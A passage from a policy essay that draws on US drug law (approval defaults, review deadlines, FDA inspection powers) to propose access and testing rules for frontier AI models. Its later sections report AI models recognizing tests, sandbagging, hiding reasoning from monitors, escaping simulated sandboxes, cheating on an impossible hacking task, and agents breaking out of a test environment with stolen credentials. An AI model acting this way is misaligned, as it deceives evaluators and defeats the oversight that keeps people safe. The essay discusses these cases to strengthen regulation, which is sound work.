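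The important change for cases where the regulator runs late was that Congress removed the clause under which an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act. The FDA still had a 180-day time limit, but if it missed the limit, the drug remained unlawful to sell. Inaction had previously exposed patients to drugs that nobody had checked, but now it mainly hurt the manufacturer, which lost money, and any patients who needed the drug.

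Under current law, the FDA's silence still counts as permission to begin a trial in people. A company may start 30 days after it sends the agency the trial's design, information about the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and data from animal tests or earlier human studies. The FDA can stop the trial at any time with a "clinical hold" if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants, or for other reasons set out in its regulations. It must explain the basis for the hold and confirm it in writing. If the company asks in writing for the hold to end, the agency must decide within 30 days and give reasons. The looser default makes sense because a trial exposes a limited number of people, under supervision and generally with their consent, whereas an approved drug may go to millions.

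### A model submitted on March 1

Suppose a developer submits a frontier model on March 1 and an understaffed regulator never finishes its review. Regulators do lose staff suddenly. In April 2025 the FDA cut about 3,500 positions, more than one employee in six, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, which predicted slower reviews as a result. The outcome for the model depends on which rule applies:

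| Rule | Date | Position if the regulator never decides |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | March 31 | The voluntary access period ends, with no legal effect. |
| Human-trial rule | March 31 | A limited trial may begin. |
| 1938 act | April 30 | Release becomes lawful. |
| 1938 act, with the longest postponement | August 28 | Release becomes lawful. |
| 1962 act | August 28 | The regulator misses its deadline, and release stays unlawful. |

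The order, as printed in the Federal Register, does not stop the developer from releasing the model on March 2. The 1938 act would block the release until April 30, and a single written notice could extend that to August 28. The 1962 act has the same 180-day limit, so its deadline is also August 28, but if the regulator is still silent then, the release remains banned.

Under the 1938 rule, officials who wanted to abandon testing could stop reviewing applications, and each model would become lawful to release after 60 days. Under the 1962 rule, the same neglect would block every new release, and developers would complain to Congress within weeks. The 1962 rule therefore protects a testing power much better against officials who don't want to use it.

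This default also gives officials an easy way to punish a company. An official who wants to hold back one developer's model can simply not act on its application. The official doesn't have to issue an order or give reasons, and the developer has nothing to appeal under a provision like section 505's. Under the 1962 rule alone, OpenAI's twelve-day wait to launch GPT-5.6 would have been compulsory and could have lasted indefinitely. So a legislature that adopts this default also needs to set a deadline that a company can enforce.

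A legislature could set different defaults for different kinds of release. It could let a developer offer a closed model to a limited number of customers after 30 days of silence from the regulator, subject to a written hold, and forbid the publication of weights, which can't be recalled, until the regulator approves it. This division seems the most useful thing an AI law could take from section 505. The case for the 30-day default would be much weaker if the developer planned to offer a closed model to hundreds of millions of people on the first day, because that would be nothing like a clinical trial.

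### What approval costs

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the harm caused by the 1962 amendments. He used data from the years before the amendments to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without them, then compared the prediction with what happened. Introductions fell from about 43 a year to about 16. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay that blames slow ethics reviews for avoidable deaths, cites Peltzman's conclusion that the amendments did not measurably improve safety and caused consumers a net loss. It also cites William Wardell, who documented in 1974 that some drugs reached American patients years after they reached British patients, and called the gap the "drug lag".

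Critics had good reasons to doubt that the law caused the whole decline. New drug introductions had begun to fall before 1962. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas later compared the United States with Britain, which had no equivalent law for most of the 1960s, and found that drug research became less productive in both countries. The fall was steeper in the United States, so regulation probably accounted for part of the American decline.

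A count of new drugs also doesn't measure whether they worked. The 1962 act required the FDA to withdraw earlier approvals of drugs that lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, as the Supreme Court explained in *Weinberger v. Hynson* (1973). National Academy of Sciences panels therefore reviewed about 4,000 drugs marketed under the 1938 rule and found that about 70 percent of the claims for them lacked substantial evidence. Some of the drugs "missing" after 1962 would presumably have lacked it too, and patients lost little by not getting them.

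The drug lag was probably real, but Peltzman probably overstated its harm. The lag also included the months when thalidomide was awaiting US approval, during which doctors abroad found that it caused severe birth defects.

The essay's stronger point is that a single standard of proof can be much too strict for some products. Regulators usually accept a 2.5 percent chance that a drug with no effect will pass a trial by luck. For a disease like pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose by trying a drug that fails, the acceptable chance would be between 23.9 and 27.8 percent if regulators weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. Drug law has become more flexible over time. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that over half of the products used an expedited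 route or a special designation, such as the one for rare diseases.

### What haste costs

The 180-day limit did little to hurry the FDA, because nothing happened to the agency when it ran late. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) even write, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, that the FDA faced no time constraints on its reviews in the two decades before 1992, although the 180-day limit was in the statute throughout. In 1992, Congress allowed the agency to collect fees from drug companies, and the agency accepted target dates in return. The targets are now six months for the most important drugs and ten months for most others.

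No law requires the FDA to meet these targets, but Congress has tied the renewal of the fees to the agency's performance, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million that the agency spent on reviewing new drugs, so the threat of losing them was serious. Reviews became considerably faster during the 1990s. It's hard to know how much the deadlines contributed, because the fees also paid for more reviewers and the FDA was sending more drugs through faster routes.

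In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared the safety of drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with that of drugs it had approved at other times. Of the 97 drugs approved just before a deadline, 14 percent later left the market for safety reasons or had to carry the FDA's strongest label warning, compared with 3 percent of the other 216 drugs.

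The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five of the warnings, but he maintained that the FDA's own records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported corrected rates of 15 percent for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent for the 226 others. The rate near deadlines was now three times the rate for other drugs, down from nearly five times. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, respectively, so a few disputed warnings could change the comparison noticeably.

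The 2012 study covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, including major label changes and safety alerts. It found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved in that rush again had more safety problems later. Carpenter and his coauthors suspected that the deadlines did the most harm to the last stage of the review, when officials settle the label and decide how to warn doctors about risks. They allowed that deadlines might still do more good than harm by getting useful drugs to patients sooner.

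In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data contained clear errors and the analysis omitted obvious alternative explanations. Once they corrected for both, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the 2008 study, so neither side was neutral. A more recent review of the research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes only a "potential link".

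The evidence that decisions bunch near deadlines seems stronger than the evidence that this causes harm. Bunching is also to be expected, because Congress can see at once that an agency has missed a deadline but may not learn for years that a rushed decision was bad. None of these studies examined automatic approval, which the FDA no longer had. If the possible loss of fees can hurry reviewers, automatic approval on a fixed date would probably hurry them more. It might also lead them to refuse any application they had not finished reviewing, which would meet the deadline without speeding up reviews.

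### The argument from delay in AI

Opponents of requiring approval for AI models rely heavily on this history. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Out of Control, starts with propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after patients in Europe could get it. The agency did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that the delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for a drug that kills people, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting for one. It adds that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to approval, while an AI model may last only 10 to 15 months.

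The last comparison is misleading because most of those years go to laboratory work and trials, while the FDA's own review has a target of six or ten months. Carpenter and Ezell also attribute the main burden of approval regulation to the experiments before the decision. AI developers already run many of the relevant tests before release, so an approval rule would not add years of new experiments unless the regulator demanded much more testing than companies do now.

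Even so, a ten-month review would use up most or all of such a model's life, while a 30-day review would use up between 7 and 10 percent. Delay is therefore a strong argument against copying the FDA's timetable, but a weaker one against a short review with a firm deadline. Castro doubts that a federal agency would meet such a deadline, and notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. The FDA's experience with fees suggests that an agency can speed up when Congress gives it both staff and a reason to hurry, but Congress took thirty years to do so.

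Waiting for approval also has different consequences in the two fields. A patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment, but customers can usually keep using the previous AI model until the new one is approved. They go without the improvements during the review, which can still matter a lot when models improve quickly, especially for people who need the new model to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do. Giving these defenders early access would reduce the harm from delay.

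The "invisible graveyard" fits AI less well. Patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug often never know it, but a developer with a finished model knows what it is losing. A regulator of frontier models might therefore face more pressure to approve too early than to wait too long.

Small companies have more reason to worry. Out of Control argues that large firms can afford lawyers and withstand long waits, while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. Limiting the rule to frontier models would exempt most of these smaller developers, since few can afford to train one. Carpenter and Ezell add that this kind of regulation may depend partly on having only a few firms to watch. If so, the regulator would have little reason to want more competitors.

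Castro's other objection is that foreign developers could release models while American companies waited for approval. Section 505 applies to anyone who puts a new drug into American commerce, including importers, and an AI law could similarly cover a foreign company that sells access to its model in the United States. But it could do very little about weights that a developer publishes abroad for anyone to download. For those models, an American approval rule would delay American competitors without keeping the capability away from people who wanted to misuse it.

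## How drug inspectors gained the power to enter, see records and take samples

A drug application contains only what the company chose to put in it, so the FDA also needs a way to check the company's claims. The 1938 act allowed factory inspections, but only with the owner's permission. A criminal case about an apple factory exposed this mistake.

### The Cardiff case

Ira Cardiff was president of a company in Yakima, Washington, that processed apples for sale in other states. When FDA inspectors asked to see the factory at a reasonable hour, he refused. Prosecutors charged him under section 301(f) of the act, which prohibited "the refusal to permit entry or inspection as authorized by section 704". The trial court fined him $300 plus costs, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Alleged refusal to permit factory inspection*.

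Section 704, however, let inspectors enter only "after first making request and obtaining permission" from the owner, operator or custodian. Cardiff had never given permission, so it was unclear what authorized inspection he had refused. An appeals court reversed his conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Cardiff* (1952).

Justice William O. Douglas considered two ways to read the law and concluded that neither gave a factory manager fair warning. Under the first, the crime was to withdraw permission after giving it, but nobody could tell how long a permission lasted or whether it had to concern the same inspection. Under the second, the law required the owner's consent and also made it a crime to withhold that consent.

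The Justice Department argued that the act could not be enforced effectively without compulsory inspection. Inspectors found about 80 percent of violations by visiting factories, and there were too few of them to police the market by sampling finished goods. Douglas accepted that this might all be true but held that the need for inspection could not make the statute's meaning clear. Only one justice dissented.

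Congress amended section 704 in August 1953, eight months after the ruling, so that inspectors no longer needed permission and could enter after showing their credentials and handing over a written notice. The amendment gave companies some protection in return by requiring inspectors to give a new notice for each inspection, finish with reasonable promptness, leave a written report of any insanitary conditions and provide a receipt for samples. FDA's *CPG Sec. 130.100 Inspectional Authority; Refusal to Permit Inspection* now tells staff that inspections do not depend on the company's consent.

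A careless AI bill could easily repeat the 1938 mistake. CAISI already tests models by agreement. A bill that simply authorized it to test them "in cooperation with developers" would seem to grant it power, but a developer that declined to cooperate could make much the same argument as Cardiff.

### What section 704 allows now

Section 704, as it now appears in the U.S. Code, lets designated FDA officers enter any factory, warehouse or other establishment where a company makes, processes, packs or holds drugs for interstate commerce. The officers must give written notice to whoever is in charge, but they need not give it in advance or name a suspected violation.

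The FDA usually arrives unannounced for routine inspections of drug factories and for those prompted by a particular concern. It generally gives notice before inspecting a factory named in a pending application, and before most foreign inspections, so that the right people and records will be there. In 2017, Congress required the FDA to announce all inspections of medical device factories except those it makes for a specific cause.

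Officers must inspect at reasonable times, within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner, but Congress did not define "reasonable". FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) interprets it as whatever is reasonably necessary to achieve the purpose of the inspection. This interpretation is generous and benefits the FDA. Inspections usually take place during business hours, but Open Casebook's *Durovic v. Palmer* notes that a challenge to an inspection outside those hours failed. Section 704 does not mention cameras, but the FDA may treat a company that obstructs necessary photographs as limiting the inspection.

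The 1938 act allowed inspection of equipment, materials, containers and labeling, but did not mention records. In 1962, Congress extended inspections of prescription drug factories to "all things therein", including records, files, processes and controls, that bear on whether the company is breaking the act. It extended this power to nonprescription drugs for human use in 1997. The 1962 change is the most useful precedent for AI, because an inspector would learn very little about what a model can do from walking through a data center.

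The wider power does not reach the following:

- Financial and pricing data.
- Sales data, except records of shipments.
- Personnel data, except the qualifications of technical and professional staff.
- Research data, except data on new drugs and certain other products that FDA rules require companies to report or open to inspection.

An AI law could copy the first two with little loss, but the other two would need care. Many of the most important records about a frontier model are research data, and a regulator might need to know how many people a developer has assigned to safety work.

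Section 704 also exempts some groups from the wider power, including ordinary pharmacies, practicing doctors and anyone who makes drugs solely for research or teaching and not for sale. If an AI law had a similar research exemption, a developer could use it to avoid inspection of models deployed internally, by arguing that a model it had not put on sale was still a research project.

The exemption contains a newer drafting error. It applies to "the third sentence" of the paragraph, which dealt with drug records until 2022, when Congress inserted a sentence about cosmetics factories ahead of it. Congress had updated the number after a similar insertion in 2002 but did not do so in 2022, so the exemption, read literally, now frees pharmacies from the sentence about cosmetics. A court would probably correct such an obvious error, but it's an unnecessary risk in a statute that carries criminal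 penalties.

### Records requests and remote assessments

Since 2012 the FDA has been able to demand a drug factory's records before an inspection or instead of one. Congress extended this power to device factories and to research sites in 2022. The FDA may ask for anything it could inspect in person, and the company must supply it within a reasonable time at its own expense. The request must describe the records and explain why the agency wants them before a visit or instead of one. The FDA's *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) gives 15 calendar days as an example of a reasonable time, or 30 if the company has to translate the documents. The agency may set a shorter period when a decision on an application is due.

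The COVID-19 pandemic made these requests much more important, because inspectors could not travel. The FDA also began to watch factories by live video and to examine company databases by screen sharing. It still uses these methods, and calls them all remote regulatory assessments. A company must answer a records request that the FDA makes under section 704, but it can decline a video tour or withdraw partway through. The FDA says it will tell the company whether a request is compulsory and, if so, under what law.

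The FDA will not penalize a company merely for declining a voluntary assessment. But it may inspect the factory in person, which the company cannot refuse, or take longer to review an application because the agency lacks information. CAISI cannot compel an inspection if a developer declines. Voluntary cooperation is therefore much more dependable in drug regulation, and an AI regulator with a compulsory power might rarely need to use it.

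American drug companies had mostly accepted inspections long before remote methods existed. In fiscal year 1988, the FDA carried out more than 20,000 inspections and asked the Justice Department to obtain warrants in only 12 cases, according to The FDA Law Blog. But the warrant count would not include a company that let inspectors in and then kept them away from important files.

### Why refusal makes a drug unlawful to sell

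Refusing entry, inspection or access to records covered by section 704 is still a prohibited act under section 301, and therefore a crime. But the government has to prosecute and prove its case to impose a penalty, and the prosecution does not by itself stop the company from selling the drug, so a large manufacturer with something serious to hide might prefer a fine to an inspection.

In July 2012, Congress added section 501(j), under which a drug counts as adulterated if the owner or operator of the factory that made it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". Adulteration usually means something like contamination or poor manufacturing, but this provision applies even if the drug itself has no defects. AgencyIQ's *FDA finalizes guidance extending inspection authority to medical devices* calls it a powerful bargaining tool, since a company must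 either grant access or lose the right to market its product.

The provision relies on prohibitions that Congress had already written. Section 301, as FDA published it in 2009, prohibited adulterating a drug in interstate commerce, and also receiving an adulterated drug there and delivering it to someone else. A wholesaler that handles the product can therefore break the law too, so the manufacturer's customers have a reason to care whether the manufacturer let inspectors in. RAPS explained that the 2012 act also allowed inspectors to detain drugs they believed to be adulterated.

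If the company goes to court, the government has to prove only what happened during the inspection, not that the drug is dangerous. If it had to prove danger, a manufacturer could benefit from hiding its worst records, because the government might be unable to make its case without them. An AI developer could benefit even more under such a rule, because experts often disagree about how dangerous a model is. It is fairly easy to establish whether the developer handed over a test log.

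Section 501(j) also gives American officials leverage over foreign factories. They cannot force their way into a plant in India or China, but they can keep an adulterated drug out of the United States. A similar rule for AI would have the same gaps as a release ban. For example, it would not cover models deployed only inside the company, so a legislature would need another penalty for those, such as a daily fine.

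The FDA's 2024 guidance gives many examples of conduct that can trigger section 501(j). Some are blatant, such as sending the staff home and telling the inspector that the factory is not producing anything. Others are subtler:

- The company leaves the inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary documents or people.
- It deletes columns from a spreadsheet, or locks the file so that inspectors cannot search or sort it.
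- It blacks out information that the FDA has a right to see.
- It halts production during the visit without a reasonable explanation.
- Its employees are plainly at work but do not answer the inspector's calls.

The spreadsheet example would apply to AI almost unchanged. A developer could hand over a summary of its red-team results without the raw transcripts, or supply logs in a format that testers could not search.

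Officials could punish a minor dispute very severely. The guidance accepts reasonable explanations for delay, such as a very large volume of records or a requirement that the inspector first put on sterile clothing. But section 501(j) contains no such exception, and the guidance does not bind the FDA. A company that sincerely believes an inspector has asked for too much must either give in or risk making all the drugs from that factory unlawful to sell. A similar rule for AI could take a model away from hundreds of millions of users because of a dispute over a few redactions. An AI statute should therefore make a reasonable explanation a defense and let a judge settle the dispute quickly, before the model becomes unlawful to offer.

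### Checking the evidence at its source

Much of the evidence in a drug application comes from hospitals, clinics and contract laboratories, which a right to enter drug factories does not obviously cover. The FDA inspects these places under its Bioresearch Monitoring program, which checks the quality of research data and the protection of the people and animals in trials. In December 2022, Congress set out this authority in detail and said that doing so did not imply the FDA had previously lacked it.

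The power covers the company that sponsors a trial, its contractors, the ethics boards that oversee research on people, and anyone else who conducts a relevant study. They must let inspectors copy records, examine equipment and procedures, and use the electronic systems that hold or analyze the data. According to FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025), FDA can inspect with or without notice, and can inspect abroad when foreign data are critical to a decision. Inspectors can compare the results in an application with the hospital's original records.

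This checking is central to drug regulation because the FDA seldom tests drugs itself. It can collect samples of raw materials, half-finished products and finished drugs, and analyze them in its laboratories. But companies run and pay for the trials on which it bases its decisions, and it mostly examines their evidence. The power to inspect makes it riskier for a company to falsify that evidence, even if no inspector ever visits a particular hospital.

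Government testers of AI have so far done nearly the opposite. CAISI and the British institute run their own tests on models, but neither has a general legal right to see a developer's internal results or question its staff. Testing a model costs far less than running a drug trial, so an AI regulator should probably do much more of its own testing than the FDA does. It would still need the developer's records, because testers with only a few weeks may miss a problem that the developer's engineers found months earlier.

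For medical devices, Congress also lets accredited private inspectors carry out some inspections. A manufacturer with a good inspection record may choose an inspector from an FDA list and pay for the inspection. The inspector cannot have financial ties to the industry, must immediately report any unreasonable risk to public health, and must send the inspection report to the FDA and the manufacturer at the same time. The FDA decides the official result and can still inspect the factory itself.

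The device program has an unusual safeguard against replacing public inspectors with private ones. If the FDA's spending on device inspections falls below a set level for two years in a row, private inspections must stop for the following year. The level started from the 2002 budget and rises 5 percent a year. Several AI proposals rely on private verifiers, and a similar clause would stop a government from using them as an excuse to shrink its own testing staff.

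### Protecting trade secrets

Drug law generally protects trade secrets by restricting what officials do with them. A company cannot keep a manufacturing process from an inspector merely because it is secret. Section 301(j) prohibits revealing trade secrets obtained through inspections, except for limited disclosures within the government and in court. A separate criminal law punishes federal employees who leak confidential business information. The Freedom of Information Act lets the FDA withhold such material from the public. The 2022 provision on research sites expressly preserves these protections.

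This arrangement would make sense for AI too, since nearly everything a regulator would want to see is commercially sensitive. But criminal penalties may not be enough to protect model weights. If a thief copied them from a government server, punishing the careless official would not get them back. Remote access could partly solve this problem. In the FDA's remote assessments, inspectors can be given read-only access to a database that stays under the company's control. Testers could similarly examine a model on the developer's own servers, provided the developer could not watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them.

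### Inspection in Europe and Britain

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses many drugs for the whole European Union, has relied on national authorities for inspections. Under the EU's 2004 medicines regulation, it can request an inspection while it assesses an application, and inspectors from the member states carry it out. A 2001 directive requires each country to let its inspectors enter manufacturers' premises, without warning if necessary, take samples and examine documents. This system avoids the cost of a central inspectorate, but the agency depends on staff it does not employ.

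Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) both assesses drugs and inspects the companies that make them, as the FDA does. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 allow its inspectors to enter business premises at a reasonable time, take samples, demand records and seize evidence. Obstructing an inspector is a crime. If a company refuses entry, a court can issue a warrant that allows the inspectors to use force. The British rules are clearer on this point than section 704, which mentions neither warrants nor force.

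### Drafting lessons

For an AI statute, the drug inspectors' experience suggests the following:

- Say outright that access does not depend on the developer's consent, and check that the penalty clause refers to a power that exists without it.
- List test results, logs, internal systems and the model itself. A right to enter the building is not enough.
- Cover contractors, outside evaluators and models in internal deployment, and keep any research exemption narrow.
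- Make continued release depend on access, so that the regulator does not have to prove a model dangerous before it has seen the evidence.
- Put the defense of reasonable explanation in the statute, with a quick hearing before a judge.
- Require each demand to identify its legal basis, describe what the regulator wants and explain why.
- Give officials access to trade secrets, with criminal penalties for leaks and strict limits on copying weights.

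## What an AI regulator would need to see before release

Drug inspectors look at equipment, batches and laboratory notebooks. In an AI company, the equivalents are the model's weights, the software around them, the training and testing records, and the people who did the work. An access clause has to name these, because a developer told only to "make the model available" could comply by giving officials an ordinary customer account.

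### From a customer account to the weights

Each kind of access answers questions that the others leave open:

| Access | What testers can learn | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the model answers customers, and whether its safeguards hold | What it could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Queries with safeguards off | The model's underlying abilities | Abilities that it does not display in a test |
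| Visible reasoning (the text a model writes while it works) | The steps toward an answer, and sometimes a sign that the model has recognized a test | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that extra training brings out, and how easily training removes the safeguards | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether the company is running the model it submitted, and clues to how the model works | Much of the mechanism, which researchers cannot yet interpret |
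| Training and test records | What went into the model, and what the developer's own tests found | Tests that nobody wrote up |
| Incident records | How the model has failed in use | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Interviews with staff | Doubts, abandoned tests and the reasons for decisions | Whatever employees are afraid to say |

Outside auditors used to work mostly with black-box access, which lets them only send queries and read answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors limited in this way will miss too much, and that they should also see the model's inner workings ("white-box" access) and the documents about its training. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, cites that paper and would give the regulator full white-box access, so that officials could repeat any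 experiment the developer can run.

Government testers now get much more access than ordinary queries allow, but only with the developer's consent. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The model still refused to proceed in 64 percent of the runs in one experiment, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This is probably because developers train models to refuse as well as putting separate filters around them, and turning off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place. A clause that asks for a version "without safeguards" should therefore say that it means without either the filters or the trained refusals.

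Testers also need the version that customers will get. The reported flaw in Anthropic's Fable was a way around its safeguards, and testers cannot find that kind of flaw in a copy without safeguards.

A regulator should have a right to roughly the access that OpenAI promised independent evaluators after an accident in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The company brought in METR, an independent nonprofit evaluator, which released a detailed report in late August, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. On September 12 Sam Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni recall in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. No outside evaluator is publicly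 known to have been promised deeper access, but OpenAI offered it voluntarily and can withdraw it.

An AI statute would have to require developers to keep records as well as let the regulator inspect them. Carpenter and Ezell point out that bank supervisors see hundreds if not thousands of indicators on each bank every quarter, while AI developers document their models inconsistently and may never write up some internal tests.

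Access to the weights also helps a regulator detect a simpler kind of cheating. *Certified Safe* warns that a developer could win approval for one model and then deploy another. A regulator could compare a digital fingerprint of the approved weights with the copy on the company's servers, but only if its right to inspect continues after release.

### When access should begin

A statute could give the regulator access before training, before internal deployment, before release, or after each substantial change. *Certified Safe* proposes two approval gates, the first before training, and models them mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. A developer planning to use more than 10^26 computing operations would need permission to start training. In its application, the developer would describe the model and its data, give a timetable, predict the model's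 abilities at several points during training, and explain its safety measures and data center security. During training, officials would compare saved copies of the model with those predictions. They could halt the run if, a third of the way through, the model was already as good as any in the world.

Requiring approval before training is mainly a defense against theft, since a trained model is worth stealing even before release. But officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, and a poor forecast could interrupt a very expensive project. A law that required developers to give notice before training, and let officials examine saved copies of the model, would provide much of the same information with less disruption.

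The case for access before internal deployment is stronger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came out of a testing environment, so an inspection at product launch could have come too late. Developers also have the most to gain from keeping internal use secret, and *Certified Safe* counts secret internal deployment among the hardest violations to detect. A legislature willing to add only one inspection to the usual check before release should add it before internal deployment.

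Testers want the finished model, because late training can change its behavior, but by the time it is ready the company has probably set a launch date. Officials could do most of the testing on an earlier version and use the last days before release to confirm the results on the final one.

"Substantial change" is the hardest term to define because developers adjust their models constantly. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers notify the regulator before retraining a released model to fix a safety problem, then rerun a sample of the tests while the model stays in service. That seems right for repairs, which nobody should delay. Stricter treatment makes sense when a developer removes a safeguard, gives a model new tools, or publishes previously private weights.

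### How long, with what computers, and where

Testers have usually had weeks, as they did with Fable, and Executive Order 14409 offers up to 30 days. Testing is also getting slower. AISI's specialists once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak but needed several hours for a later generation of models, a 40-fold increase, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Several hours fits easily into 30 days, but the work would no longer fit if the next generations brought another 40-fold increase.

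A fixed testing period protects the developer, but the developer could also run it out by supplying a broken connection or incomplete files. The clock should start only when testers have working access and the records they asked for, and stop whenever the developer withdraws either. An AI law could state this rule explicitly, whereas Frances Kelsey had to improvise it when she reviewed thalidomide.

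Testers need computing power nearly as much as they need time. If they have too little, they may underestimate what a criminal group or foreign government could get from the same model by running it for longer. The developer should have to supply, at its own expense, at least as much computing power as it used for its own tests of the same danger.

The testing site can itself be a hazard. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what the task called for. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By October 1 it was able to resume most of its work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A regulator with compulsory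 access would run more of these tests, on more models, so the statute should hold the regulator to security standards too. *Certified Safe* suggests grading data centers by the strongest attacker they could keep out, and a legislature could apply the same grades to government laboratories. Tighter controls make the tests less realistic, and testers will have to accept some of that loss.

### Why a good result can be wrong

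Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. A dishonest AI developer could try something similar, but an honest developer's model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognize tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic tools or data can reveal to a model that it is being tested, so testers need realistic material from the developer, such as working copies of the software the model will use after release.

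A model can also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the law firm CMS, in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes do this when prompted, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. That finding concerns older models, so it offers limited reassurance about current ones. A developer could also make a model underperform deliberately. Researchers have shown that a "password-locked" model can imitate a weaker one until someone enters the password. Testers are unlikely to uncover the hidden ability with ordinary queries. Fine-tuning gives them a better chance, because further training on a task may bring out an ability that the model has not displayed.

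Until recently, testers could learn a good deal from a model's visible reasoning. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

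AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, 凤凰网 reported. Counting its refusals as failures lowers the rate to about one run in six. A newer model from an unnamed developer succeeded in 32 percent of its attempts, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Monitoring still works, but a regulator should not assume that it will work as well on next year's models.

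Scores can also be too high. The AI Security Institute once gave a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's test systems, which set off a security alert. If it had succeeded, it might have received credit for solving the task. Testers need the full record of each run to tell whether the model solved the task or cheated.

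Evidence that a model can do something dangerous is therefore fairly strong once testers have ruled out cheating, while evidence that it can't is much weaker. A statute should not treat a test that finds no dangerous capability as proof that the model is safe, or let the developer use it as a complete defense if the model later causes harm. It should also require developers to tell the regulator before they adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read. Winter (2026) goes further in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that making AI more capable must not reduce our ability to scrutinize it.

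### What the clause could say

A legislature could put most of this into a few paragraphs:

> (1) A developer shall give the regulator access to a frontier model from its first internal deployment, for at least 30 days before its release, and after any substantial change. Access does not depend on the developer's consent.
>
> (2) The developer shall provide the version it intends to release; a version without filters or trained refusals, or the means to make one; the full text of the model's reasoning; the ability to fine-tune the model and examine its weights; and computing resources at least equal to those it used in its own tests.
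>
> (3) The developer shall keep and produce records of training, testing and incidents, including unfavorable and unfinished tests, and shall allow private interviews with employees and contractors.
>
> (4) The 30 days do not run while the developer withholds anything this section requires.
>
> (5) The developer shall not train a model on the regulator's tests or alter a model to affect their results.
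>
> (6) The regulator shall examine weights on secure equipment under the developer's control, and shall not copy them unless a test requires it.

The phrase "unfavorable and unfinished" is included because a company can abandon a test as soon as it starts to go badly. Under paragraph 6, the regulator would need to be able to withhold its questions and results from the developer. Developers will also object that paragraphs 2 and 3 expose trade secrets, an objection that is partly constitutional.

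The regulator would not need everything in the clause for every model. For a minor update, the records and a few days of querying the model might be enough. But the regulator should still be able to get everything in the clause, because a tester who finds something strange in the first week will need deeper access the following week.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

An engineer may know things the documents don't record, such as which test the company dropped and why. Volkswagen's deception came out in August 2015 after an employee disobeyed supervisors and told American regulators about the devices.

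A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain such employees' position can be. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

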